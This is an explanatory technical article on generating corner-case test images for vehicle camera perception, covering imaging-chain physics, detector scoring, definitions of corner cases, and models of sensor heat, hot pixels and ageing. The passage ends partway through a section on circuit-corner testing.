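# Generating corner cases for vehicle camera perception from sensor and image-processing models

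## What happens between the road and the detector, and what is a corner case?

Camera perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that locates road users, signs and lane markings in camera images. Its core is usually an object detector, a neural network trained on large collections of labelled road images. The detector can fail on images unlike those in its training set, and even an ordinary street can produce such an image if the sensor is hot, the lens has drifted out of focus or the exposure is wrong.

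These conditions are rare, and recording them on purpose is slow and expensive. Engineers therefore also generate images from models of the camera's design and run the detector on them to find out where and how often it fails. Chip designers already do something similar when they check a circuit at extremes of temperature and voltage before relying on it.

### From a stop sign to a finished image

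When a vehicle's camera views a stop sign some distance ahead in daylight, the imaging chain turns light from the sign into the image a detector receives. The chain consists of optics, sensor, exposure control and image processing. Elmquist and Negrut (2021), in *Modeling Cameras for Autonomous Vehicle and Robot Simulation*, divide the camera into lens system, image sensor and image signal processor (ISP), and note that each makes the final image differ somewhat from the true scene. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the automotive imaging chain in finer steps.

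Light reflects off the sign and enters the lens, which focuses it onto the sensor. Light from each point on the sign spreads over a small patch of the sensor, and the pattern of that patch is the point spread function (PSF) of the lens. The lens also makes straight lines look slightly curved and darkens the edges of the picture.

A pixel measures how much light arrives but not its colour, so a colour filter array sits on top of the sensor. The most common one, the Bayer pattern, repeats a two-by-two block of one red, one blue and two green filters. The red face of the sign registers mainly in one pixel out of four, while its white letters register in all of them. Carmakers also use patterns such as RCCC and RCCB, in which clear pixels (the C) replace some or most of the coloured ones. With clear pixels, the sensor collects more light but records less colour information.

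Under the filter, each pixel converts incoming photons into electric charge for as long as the exposure lasts. Heat also produces some charge, even without light. This is called dark current, and a defective pixel with abnormally high dark current, known as a hot pixel, appears as a bright dot. A readout circuit then passes the signal to an analogue-to-digital converter, which converts it to a whole number. A 12-bit converter, for example, has 4,096 possible values. Most automotive sensors are CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) sensors, which often read the image line by line, so the top and bottom of the sign are captured at slightly different times.

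The resulting grid of numbers is called the RAW image, though it is seldom completely unprocessed. Kühr and colleagues list several steps that manufacturers already perform on the sensor chip, among them defective pixel correction, cropping, tone mapping and simple noise reduction. Many automotive sensors also achieve a high dynamic range by combining several light-sensitive elements in each pixel or by merging exposures with different settings. These details matter when simulating faults because, for example, a hot pixel that the chip corrects never reaches the detector.

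The ISP turns the RAW image into a finished colour image. It fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure (demosaicing), usually reduces the number of brightness levels, and may adjust colour and contrast, remove noise, rescale and compress. The detector then receives the sign as a small patch of red and white pixels. Software on the vehicle or logic on the sensor also uses the images to set the exposure time and gain for later frames.

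### How engineers score a detector

A detector outputs a rectangular box, a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence value for each object it finds. Faults in the imaging chain can affect all three. Elmquist and Negrut give the example of blurred object edges. Blur may cause the network to miss an object, but they consider a misplaced box more likely because the exact edge is uncertain.

To decide whether a box is good enough, engineers compare it with a true box, which in most datasets a person has drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, write the same quantity for labelled pixels as

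IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP (true positives) counts pixels in both regions, FP (false positives) those only in the predicted region and FN (false negatives) those only in the true one. Suppose the true box around the sign measures 40 by 40 pixels and the detector's box has the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000 together, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is also 10 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 900 pixels out of 2,300 and the IoU to 0.39. With the common threshold of 0.5, the detector has found the sign when its box has slipped sideways and has missed it when the box has slipped diagonally.

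*A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (Tülleners, Moers and colleagues, 2023) matches detections to true objects by distance rather than overlap, so the same detections can score differently than they would in a test that uses overlap.

Once every box has been marked correct or incorrect, the same counts, TP, FP and FN, apply to whole objects. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the minimum confidence for accepting a box. Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose that minimum. To compute it, engineers sort all boxes by confidence, accept them one at a time from the highest down, and take the area under the curve of precision against recall.

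The table below gives an invented case with four stop signs and five predicted boxes. On the ordinary images, the detector finds three signs and raises two false alarms. On the degraded images, it outputs the same boxes with the same confidences, except that the second box no longer meets the overlap threshold.

| Confidence | Ordinary: verdict | Precision | Recall | Degraded: verdict | Precision | Recall |
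|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2/2 | 2/4 | false | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | false | 2/3 | 2/4 | false | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | correct | 3/4 | 3/4 | correct | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | false | 3/5 | 3/4 | false | 2/5 | 2/4 |

Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, so AP on the ordinary images is ¼ × (1 + 1 + ¾), or about 69%. On the degraded images it is ¼ × (1 + ½), or 37.5%. One misplaced box lowers AP by 31 points because it counts as both a false alarm and a missed sign. In real test sets, which contain thousands of objects, a single misplaced box affects AP in the same way, but only by a tiny amount. Benchmarks differ in the overlap they require and in how they draw the curve, so AP values from different tests are not directly comparable.

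AP also does not measure danger, since it counts a stop sign missed at ten metres the same as one missed at a hundred. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to the usual metrics for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel with a class), which ignore the driving task. A failure rate, the probability of a defined error under a stated distribution of operating conditions, is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but someone has to specify that distribution.

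### Competing definitions of a corner case

"Corner case" has no universally accepted definition. Bolte and colleagues complained of this in 2019, and Tülleners and colleagues found the same in 2023.

"Corner case" has its most concrete meaning in chip design. A circuit has to work over a range of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature, and over years of ageing. If each of these is an axis, the permitted conditions fill a box whose corners are the extreme combinations. Temperature, voltage and age alone give eight corners. A design that fails at any corner has too little margin. *Impact of circuit-level non-idealities on vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to driving by testing perception at circuit corners of temperature and ageing.

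Road-safety vocabularies still define a corner case as a combination of parameter values, but most don't require the values to be extreme. *Corner case* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values within a scenario. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) calls a single rare value an edge case. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), also describes corner cases as combinations of normal operational parameters, and adds that not all of them are edge cases. *A-Eye* (2022) instead gives the technical meaning as a situation outside normal operating parameters. The difference matters because a camera that fails inside its specified range has a defect, whereas a failure outside that range means someone has used the camera where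 they should not have.

Machine vision researchers instead defined corner cases by what is in the scene. Bolte and colleagues proposed that a corner case is a "relevant object (class) in relevant location" that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. All three conditions have to hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable, but it doesn't qualify because it is irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian behaving erratically far from the vehicle's path doesn't qualify either, because the location is irrelevant. To measure predictability, the group trains a network to forecast each video frame from the preceding ones and takes the difference between the forecast and the actual frame.

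The same research group later sorted corner cases by level. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, order the levels by how hard the cases are to detect:

- pixel level: a few wrong pixels (a local outlier, such as dead pixels or a leaf on the windscreen) or very many (a global outlier, such as overexposure at the end of a tunnel);
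- domain level: a change of weather, place or time of day;
- object level: something unfamiliar, such as a bear in a residential street;
- scene level: familiar things in unusual numbers or places, such as a fallen tree on the road;
- scenario level: a sequence of images, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer.

They also adopt the definition of Bolte and colleagues, which fits their own lowest level badly because a dead pixel is not an object in any location on the road.

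In *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), Florian Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and gave the sensor its own layer, with a hardware level and a physical level. For cameras, the resulting table, reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022), lists a dead pixel and a broken lens under the hardware level, and dirt on the lens and overexposure under the physical level. Tülleners and colleagues combine this division with the older one between local and global effects, so a hardware or physical problem can have either. The scheme also has a layer for faults that come from the network's own design.

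Corner cases that arise in the camera have not always received much attention, even though they have a name. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2022) leaves out anomalies at the sensor layer and the pixel level. The generator that Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner built covers every level in principle, but uses separate scripts that run during the simulation for dead pixels and overexposure.

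The newest definition starts from the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, treat the sensor as a function S that turns a real situation x into an observation S(x). An observation with label y is a corner case if

P(S(x), y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training set. They separate semantic cases, in which the label itself is new, from co-variate cases, in which the labels are familiar but the image as a whole is not. Pixel-level faults fall among the co-variate ones. It follows that a corner case stops being one as soon as the developers add such images to the training set.

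There are two difficulties with this. First, any particular photograph has a probability close to zero, so the result depends on how one estimates density. Schmidt and colleagues estimate it from distances or fitted distributions inside a neural network. Second, a detector can fail on familiar kinds of images. It may have trained on plenty of very noisy night images and still miss a sign in one because the noise has destroyed the information needed to detect it.

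### A hot sensor and a defocused lens

The definitions differ most clearly on faults that don't change the scene. In the table, the stop sign and the street are ordinary, but either the sensor is hot or the lens is out of focus.

| Definition | Hot sensor | Defocused lens |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme of a specified range, as in chip design | Yes, at the temperature limit | Only if engineers give focus a specified range too |
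| Rare combination of values, BSI | Edge case alone; corner case together with, say, darkness | Edge case alone; corner case together with, say, darkness |
| Unpredictable relevant object, Bolte and colleagues | No | No |
| Levels from pixel to scenario, Breitenstein and colleagues | Pixel level: local for hot pixels, global for a general rise in dark current | Between pixel and domain level |
| Sensor layer | Hardware level | Hardware level |
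| Near-zero probability in training, Schmidt and colleagues | Yes, co-variate, unless the training set holds such images | Yes, co-variate, unless the training set holds such images |

The two "no" entries need some explanation. Hot pixels stay in the same place and a steady blur looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a network that forecasts frames should largely predict both. Random noise changes from frame to frame and would raise the forecasting error, even though no object has done anything unexpected. Bolte and colleagues also restrict the relevant classes in their experiments to people and vehicles, so a stop sign that vanishes in noise would not count, whatever the cause.

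Defocus is hard to classify for a different reason. Every pixel value in a blurred image can be normal, and only the relation between neighbouring pixels is wrong. That makes defocus more like a domain shift, described in the scheme as a constant change in appearance, than an outlier.

The chip designer's sense of "corner case" seems to be the best foundation for testing cameras, because it refers to conditions that an engineer can set and measure. However, it doesn't include the detector. Tülleners and colleagues define a perception corner case by its effect, as a situation that may lead to erroneous detections and so to something unexpected while driving. They distinguish an a-priori corner case, which experts expect to be hard, from an a-posteriori one, in which a given network misses the object. An image from a simulated hot sensor starts as an a-priori case and becomes an a-posteriori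 one only for the networks that miss an object in it. In practice, then, a corner case is a rare or extreme condition, here mainly one that arises in the camera, under which the perception system is likely to fail.

### Three ways to make a hard image

A design-based model computes the hard image from the camera's parameters. Its inputs are quantities such as temperature, exposure time, pixel size or focal length, and its equations describe what the hardware does with light and charge. The circuit-corner study by Yu and colleagues is design-based because it combines recorded images with statistical models of the circuits.

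A model can also learn to generate corner images from examples. In *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Efficient Validation*, Yu and Li train a neural network to translate ordinary images into corner images. They object that each physical model, including the one from the 2017 study, serves a single task and may not be very accurate in practice. A learned generator needs no equations for the camera, but it does need images of the condition in question, which are scarce. In *Data-Driven Parameterized Corner Synthesis for Efficient Validation of Perception Systems*, Yu and Li (2023) report a version that needs only a few corner samples and produces images for a chosen operating condition. The boundary with design-based models is not sharp, since learned components can replace one stage of a camera model and leave the others physical, as Elmquist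 and Negrut point out.

The easiest way to generate difficult test images is to apply a generic corruption to finished images. For Gaussian noise, a program draws a random number from a bell curve of width σ for each colour value of each pixel, adds it to that value and clips the result to the permitted range. This method requires no knowledge of any camera, which helps because much of what sensor chips and ISPs do is specific to the manufacturer. It also gives every detector the same test.

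Real sensor noise enters near the start of the image-processing chain, and the later stages change it. In the simplest kind of demosaicing, each missing red value is the average of the nearest red pixels. A single hot pixel under a red filter therefore passes half of its excess to each of the four pixels directly above, below and beside it, and a quarter to each of the four diagonal ones. The detector receives a reddish blotch of three by three pixels. Noise added independently to each pixel of the finished image does not spread to neighboring pixels in this way.

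A further weakness, probably the more serious one for safety work, is that σ does not correspond to anything in the vehicle. A manufacturer can log how often its sensors reach 85 °C, but cannot log how often they reach σ = 25 without a model that connects that number to some temperature, exposure and ISP setting. Without such a model, an engineer can rank detectors by how well they tolerate noise but cannot turn the results into a failure rate on the road.

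### A recorded image or a rendered scene

Yu and colleagues start with a nominal image, one that a real camera recorded under ordinary conditions, and degrade it. Such an image shows real streets and often already has labels. The labels stay valid unless the degradation is too severe. If the simulated noise completely hides a stop sign, for example, a missed detection reflects a limit of the camera rather than a weakness of the network.

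Recorded images have a drawback because they have already passed through one imaging chain. Where the sky has saturated to white, its true brightness is lost. The original camera's noise and blur remain in the image along with any the model adds. Pixel values in a finished image are usually no longer proportional to the light that produced them, so a sensor model has to start from RAW data or from an estimate of it made by reversing the ISP. The exposure was also set during the original drive, and later calculation cannot fully show how exposure control would have reacted.

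A rendered scene avoids these problems. Computer graphics supply exact labels and the light that reaches the lens, and a complete virtual camera turns that light into an image. The trade publication AEI describes a commercial example, a lens-to-sensor simulation developed jointly by Sony and the software company Ansys. In the article, a Sony manager says the company based its sensor model on the internal architecture of its image sensors. Rendering also allows closed-loop tests, in which the simulated vehicle responds to the detector's output and the next image changes accordingly. Elmquist and Negrut stress that closed-loop tests need images that are consistent over time and generated at about real-time speed, whereas images for offline tests can be generated more slowly, with a more elaborate sensor model.

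The drawback is that this approach relies on a virtual world. Elmquist and Negrut warn that if that world is too simple, even a sophisticated camera model will not make the simulation useful. A detector may miss a rendered stop sign because the simulated sensor is hot, or because the graphics do not look like a street. Running the detector on the same scene through a simulated camera without the fault helps to tell these causes apart, but not entirely, since a little extra noise may be enough to make the detector miss a sign that is already hard to recognise in the rendering.

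## How do heat, ageing and weak light become errors in an image?

A design-based model has to compute the value each pixel produces from a given amount of light, whether the street scene is recorded or rendered. In weak light, a pixel collects so few electrons that random fluctuations are large compared with the signal. Heat adds electrons unrelated to the scene, and years of use damage some pixels and transistors.

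### The sensor equation

For one pixel and one exposure, the usual model is

y = clip( round( K × (L + D + R) + b ) ).

Here y is the pixel's value in the RAW image. L is the number of electrons that light frees in the pixel (photoelectrons), and D is the number that heat frees (dark electrons). R is the read noise, the error that the readout circuit adds. The gain K converts electrons into digital steps, and the offset b is a constant that keeps noise in a black image from pushing values below zero. The converter then rounds the result and clips it to its range. The linear version of EMVA 1288, the European Machine Vision Association's camera-testing standard, uses essentially the same equation (EMVA, 2021).

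Photons arrive at random, so L varies even when the light is perfectly steady. If the average is μ photoelectrons, the probability of getting exactly n follows the Poisson distribution,

P(L = n) = μⁿ e^(−μ) / n!,

whose variance equals its mean. The typical fluctuation is therefore √μ, which is 10 electrons out of 100 (10%) but only 100 out of 10,000 (1%). This photon noise comes from the light itself, and no improvement to the sensor can remove it.

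To relate these counts to light levels, EMVA gives the average number of photons that hit a pixel as 50.34 × A × t × λ × E, where A is the pixel's area in square micrometres, t the exposure in milliseconds, λ the wavelength in micrometres and E the light on the sensor in microwatts per square centimetre. A pixel of 3 by 3 micrometres, exposed for 20 ms to green light (0.55 micrometres) at 1 microwatt per square centimetre, receives about 4,980 photons. If 70% of photons free an electron, about 0.03 microwatts per square centimetre is enough to produce 100 photoelectrons in the same exposure.

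The number of dark electrons also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean d × t, where d is the dark current and t is the exposure time. Read noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ does not depend on the amount of light. Rounding to the nearest step of the analog-to-digital converter adds an error with a variance of 1/12 of the step size squared. If a 12-bit converter covers 10,000 electrons, one step is about 2.4 electrons and the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 electrons.

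The variances of independent errors add up. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the average light signal divided by the standard deviation of the total, is therefore

SNR = μ / √( μ + d·t + σ² + 1/(12K²) ).

The formula holds only below saturation. A pixel can store only a limited charge, but EMVA notes that the signal normally reaches the converter's maximum before the pixel is full. Beyond that point, more light doesn't change the output, and the noise disappears because every fluctuation is clipped to the same maximum value. If a simulation adds noise to a saturated sky without clipping the values again, it produces speckles that would not appear in a real sensor's image.

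### What heat adds

Dark current rises steeply with temperature. Earlier releases of the EMVA standard described it by

d(T) = d_ref × 2^((T − T_ref) / T_d),

where d_ref is the dark current at a reference temperature T_ref, and T_d is the number of degrees that doubles it.

In a hypothetical camera, a pixel has a dark current of 20 electrons per second at 25 °C, which doubles every 7.5 °C. It collects 100 photoelectrons during a 20 ms exposure and has a read noise of 2 electrons. At 25 °C, heat adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 electrons, and the SNR, ignoring the small rounding error, is 100 / √(100 + 0.4 + 4), or about 9.8. Heating the sensor by 60 °C, to 85 °C, doubles the dark current eight times, to 5,120 electrons per second. Heat then adds about 102 electrons, slightly more than the light does, and the SNR falls to 100 / √(100 + 102.4 + 4), or about 7.0.

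The loss depends heavily on how much light there is. The table gives the SNR of the same pixel for other light levels.

| Photoelectrons | 25 °C (0.4 dark electrons) | 55 °C (6.4) | 85 °C (102.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |

In bright light the hot sensor performs almost as well as the cool one, but in very weak light its noise exceeds the signal. Heat is therefore dangerous mainly in the dark, for instance when a car that has stood in the sun drives into an unlit garage. Ordinary test drives may never reveal the problem because, as the 55 °C column shows, most of the degradation occurs in the last 30 degrees.

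The example's doubling interval of 7.5 °C is realistic. For the astronomical CMOS sensor in *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026), the manufacturer gives an interval of 7.2 °C, and the measured dark current at 35 °C is 35 ± 18 electrons per second. The example's formula gives about 50 at that temperature, within the measured range. But the effect of a small difference in the interval grows with temperature. With an interval of 7.2 °C, heat would add 129 electrons at 85 °C, and the SNR would be 6.6.

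The formula is less certain than the interval. EMVA dropped it from Release 4 because many modern CMOS sensors no longer follow such a simple curve, and now asks only for the measured values. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) describes a camera in which thermal dark current becomes significant only above 0 °C. Below that, a glow from the sensor's own amplifiers dominates and barely changes with temperature. A weak glow on a cold sensor hardly matters in a car's short exposures, but a departure from the curve at 85 °C or 100 °C would matter a great deal, so an engineer should not extrapolate that far from room-temperature measurements.

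The sensor can easily subtract the average dark signal of 102 electrons, which makes the whole image slightly brighter, but a fluctuation of about 10 electrons around that average remains. *Charge-domain signal clamping and extended dark signal cancellation* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes an automotive sensor from Samsung that keeps its black level stable up to a chip temperature of 120 °C at an exposure of 11 ms. A simulation of this sensor that brightened the image by the full dark signal would test the detector on a fault that the hardware already corrects.

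Sources differ on whether heat also increases read noise. EMVA assumes that only dark current depends on temperature. *Stagioni* (Kodukula, Katrawala et al., 2020) describes read noise as strongly temperature-dependent too, with a variance of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C a capacitance. But by that formula, warming from 25 °C to 85 °C (298 to 358 kelvin) raises the variance by only 20%, so read noise of 2 electrons becomes 2.2. This increase is small compared with the 256-fold growth in dark current, so EMVA's simplification introduces little error.

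These formulas use the temperature of the silicon, which can be much hotter than the surrounding air. Kodukula and colleagues studied sensors with a vision processor stacked directly underneath. In their thermal model of a 2.5-watt system, the sensor cools by about 13 °C within 20 ms after the processor stops. If dark current doubles every 7.5 °C, it would drop to less than a third from one frame to the next, and a camera model that takes only the weather as input would miss this change.

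### How engineers measure the terms

To find the gain and the noise, EMVA uses the photon transfer method. The tester points the sensor at an even light source and records two images at each of several exposure levels. Subtracting one image of a pair from the other cancels the fixed differences between pixels, and half the variance of the result is the noise that changes from frame to frame. Below saturation, this variance rises in a straight line with the average brightness:

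variance of y = K²σ² + 1/12 + K × (mean of y − mean of y in the dark).

The slope of the line is the gain, K. If the mean rises by 1,000 steps and the variance by 400, then K is 0.4 steps per electron, and 1,000 steps correspond to 2,500 electrons. The line's starting height gives the dark noise, which is almost entirely read noise at very short exposures.

To measure dark current, the tester covers the lens and records images at six or more exposure times. The mean dark signal grows in proportion to the exposure time, and the slope is the dark current. The tester then repeats the series at six or more temperatures spread evenly over the camera's operating range, waiting at each one until the values are stable. If the camera subtracts its dark signal automatically, the mean stays flat, but the variance still grows with exposure time, so the tester can use it to measure the dark current.

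Even careful measurements of a camera's noise vary slightly. *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) compares two measurements of the same camera taken about three months apart. In the second, the dark-noise constant was about 3% lower, which Koren links to temperature, and the photon-noise constant was about 1% higher.

The linear method also requires nearly unprocessed data, which is a more serious limitation for cars. The noise in each pixel has to be independent of the noise in its neighbours, and demosaicing, noise reduction and sharpening all break that condition. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* describes the simple linear model as insufficient for a growing number of cameras, which is why Release 4 includes a second, more general method that measures performance without relying on the photon transfer curve. Sensors that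 merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range image pose a similar problem, and in March 2026 Koren still listed them as unfinished work. In principle, an engineer can apply the sensor equation to each exposure and then merge the results as the chip does, but this requires details that only the manufacturer may have.

### Hot pixels and other differences between pixels

Real pixels differ slightly in gain, offset and dark current, so a model has to give each pixel its own values instead of the shared ones used so far. Engineers call the variation in dark signal dark signal nonuniformity (DSNU) and the variation in sensitivity photo response nonuniformity (PRNU). Both form a pattern that stays in place from frame to frame.

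DSNU is most visible in dark images, whereas PRNU grows in proportion to the light. At 10,000 photoelectrons, photon noise is 1% of the signal, so a PRNU of 1% is equally large, and in brighter light it exceeds the photon noise. According to EMVA, the variation between pixels is typically 0.3 to 1% of the signal. Testers measure it by averaging 100 to 500 images, which cancels most of the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern.

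A camera can store such a pattern and subtract it, but part of the pattern changes with temperature because each pixel has its own dark current. A correction recorded at 25 °C therefore leaves much of the pattern in place at 85 °C. The EMVA standard does not yet cover the spread of dark current between pixels, although this is essential for modelling a hot sensor. An engineer with only a standard datasheet must measure the spread separately or guess it.

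Hot pixels are the extreme end of that spread. *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors* (2017) fits a statistical mixture to the pixels of an image sensor and finds that about 0.19% were very hot and a further 1.3% moderately hot. On a sensor with one million pixels, that would be 1,900 very hot pixels and 13,000 moderately hot ones. According to the paper, no one had done a comparable study of CMOS sensors, so the shares may be quite different in a car. Still, the moderately hot pixels suggest that simulating hot pixels as a few white dots on an otherwise perfect image is too simple.

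Whether a pixel looks hot also depends on the conditions. Suppose a pixel in the example sensor has 100 times the normal dark current. At 25 °C it collects 40 extra electrons in 20 ms, which is hardly noticeable in daylight. At 85 °C, if it follows the same doubling rule, it collects about 10,240, enough to saturate a sensor whose range ends at 10,000. *TEQUILA* (2026), which describes an instrument for astronomy, attributes the many hot pixels in its dark images to the relatively high operating temperature and not to a defective sensor. That sensor was at −10 °C, which is warm for astronomy because exposures are far longer than in a car.

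Longer exposure and higher gain also make hot pixels brighter. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which simulates camera faults to build a dataset, models a hot pixel's brightness as rising linearly with exposure time and increasing with the ISO setting, the photographic measure of gain. Night driving, which calls for longer exposures and higher gain, therefore makes hot pixels more visible even on a cool sensor. The paper also covers faults in the readout circuits, which can leave a whole row or column black or saturated.

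No general threshold separates defective pixels from good ones. EMVA leaves the choice of threshold to the user and asks for a histogram showing what share of pixels deviates from the mean by more than any given amount. The histogram suits simulation because a program can sample each pixel's deviation directly from it.

### What ageing changes

New hot pixels appear throughout a camera's life. *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* attributes them to cosmic rays. In the measurements that *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) reviews, the number grows linearly with time, at 0.035 defects per month per million pixels in one study. At that rate, an eight-megapixel camera would gain about 50 hot pixels in 15 years.

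The rate depends strongly on the sensor's design. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, fitted a power law for CMOS sensors in which

defects per unit area ∝ (pixel size)^(−3.07) × (ISO)^0.5.

Halving the pixel size multiplies the number of defects on a sensor of the same area by about 8.4, while the number of pixels only quadruples. Raising the ISO setting fourfold doubles the number of defects, perhaps partly because higher gain makes weak defects visible. These relationships are averages over many cameras, and individual cameras can differ. *Temporal Image Forensics* reports two Pentax cameras that showed no growth in the number of defects at ISO 3200.

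Fifty hot pixels are unlikely to affect a detector much. If they are scattered at random over eight million pixels, the chance that any fall on a stop sign of 40 by 40 pixels is about 1%. If 0.19% of all pixels were hot, the sign would contain three on average. So ageing by cosmic rays seems a much smaller problem than heat, unless image processing enlarges the defects or the pixels are very small.

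Engineers speed up other kinds of ageing by running sensors hot and above their normal voltage. In *A Chip and Pixel Qualification Methodology on Imaging Sensors*, Chen, Guertin and colleagues tested 18 CMOS sensors of 512 by 512 pixels this way at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, at up to 85 °C and 6.5 volts instead of the normal 3.3. Few new hot pixels appeared, in random places, and the spread between pixels grew by only 2 to 3%. The sensors' response to light changed more. The group counted a 10% change as failure and estimated that 0.1% of sensors would fail within about 112 years at 27 °C and normal voltage.

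A sensor's estimated lifetime means little without the temperatures behind it. The 112-year figure is for 27 °C, which is mild for a camera behind a windscreen. The group's model has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, so ageing at 85 °C is about 80 times as fast, and continuous operation at that temperature would shorten the 112 years to about 1.4. However, a car spends only a small part of its life at 85 °C, and Chen and colleagues stress that the sensors still worked very well after a 10% change. They also tested an old design with large transistors.

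In random telegraph noise, a pixel's output jumps back and forth between two or more fixed levels. The usual explanation is that a defect in a transistor, known as a trap, repeatedly captures and releases an electron. A program can simulate this by adding a fixed amount to each affected pixel's output in some frames and nothing in others. Unlike a hot pixel, such a pixel flickers, so subtracting a stored image does not remove the error.

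In *High-Temperature Annealing of Random Telegraph Noise in a Stacked CMOS Image Sensor* (2026), a group at the chipmaker TSMC aged an 8.3-megapixel sensor by raising the voltage from 3.1 to 6 volts, which makes fast electrons damage the transistors (hot-carrier stress). The sensor has about a million readout transistors, each shared by eight pixels. Before the test, 5,188 of them, or 0.5%, showed telegraph noise. After 13 hours of stress at −35 °C, another 28,388 did. The group then heated the sensor to 240 °C for six hours, and about 98% of the newly noisy transistors returned to normal.

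The damage was worse when the stress took place at low temperatures, in a test range from −35 °C to 120 °C. Dark current, however, is highest in a hot sensor, so no single temperature gives the worst circuit corner. A model therefore needs the temperature during past use as well as the temperature at exposure. The paper also cites work in which transistors shorter than about 100 nanometres age faster when hot. The test voltage was about twice normal, so the counts do not translate directly into years on the road.

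### Adding the effect to a recorded image

Chen and colleagues did not stop at measuring aged sensors. They also took an image of Saturn and recomputed it as pixels with 10, 15 and 20% degradation would have recorded it, in order to see when the picture became unacceptable. Engineers can do the same with road images, provided they add each effect at the point in the imaging chain where it arises. For a finished colour image, this means working backwards first:

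1. Decompress the file and reverse the tone curve, so that the values are proportional to light again.
2. Reverse the colour correction and white balance to return to the sensor's own red, green and blue values.
3. At each pixel, keep only the colour that its filter measured and drop the two that demosaicing filled in.
4. Subtract the offset and divide by the gain to get an estimated number of electrons.
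5. Add the dark electrons, hot pixels or other effects, then apply the gain and offset, round and clip.
6. Process the resulting RAW image into a finished one again.

Failing to reverse the tone curve is enough to cause large errors. Suppose the maximum value of 255 in a finished 8-bit image represents 10,000 electrons, and the ISP used a simple curve with an exponent of 1/2.2. A pixel with the value 64 then received 10,000 × (64/255)^2.2, or about 480 electrons. Treating the value as proportional to light would give about 2,510 electrons, and the photon noise added would suit a pixel five times as bright. Real ISPs are harder to reverse because many brighten each region by an amount that depends on its surroundings.

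In step 5, a program that applies the whole sensor equation adds photon noise and read noise that the recording already contains. For heat, the program can avoid this by adding only the difference between the hot and the cool sensor, because the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. In the example, the program adds a random Poisson count with a mean of 102.4 − 0.4 = 102 electrons. If the sensor corrects its black level, the program then subtracts 102 from every pixel.

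To simulate weaker light, a program has to scale down the recorded signal and then add noise, because scaling removes too much of it. Suppose a pixel recorded 400 photoelectrons with 2 electrons of read noise, and the engineer wants the same street with a quarter of the light. Dividing by four gives the right average, 100, but it divides the variance by 16, from 404 to about 25. A real exposure at that light level would have a variance of 104, so the program has to add noise with a variance of about 79. If it added the full 104, the total would be 129, about 24% too much, and the detector would look worse than it is.

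This calculation works only if the engineer knows how much noise the recording contains. After an ISP has reduced the noise, what remains varies across the image and is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Reversing the tone curve does not restore the original noise.

The true brightness of saturated highlights also cannot be recovered. A white pixel with the value 255 may have collected 10,000 electrons or received enough light to produce 100,000. With a quarter of the light, the first pixel should turn grey and the second should stay white, but both have the same value in the recording. Headlights and street lamps, which matter most in night scenes, are usually saturated.

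Lossy compression also discards information. JPEG, for example, divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. Rounding removes weak, fine patterns entirely, including the edges of small, distant objects and much of the noise. Reversing the steps gives a plausible RAW image, but it may not be the one the sensor produced.

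Starting from stored RAW images reduces most of these problems. But the chip has often already corrected its defective pixels in those images, so the engineer has to add simulated hot pixels and then run a copy of that correction step.

### Testing stop-sign detection at circuit corners

In a 2017 circuit-corner study, Yu and colleagues applied this approach to road images, using statistical circuit models of temperature and ageing. The models are statistical because manufacturing variation makes two chips of the same type differ. A model of a hot, old circuit therefore gives a distribution of images for each scene, and the test has to sample from it.

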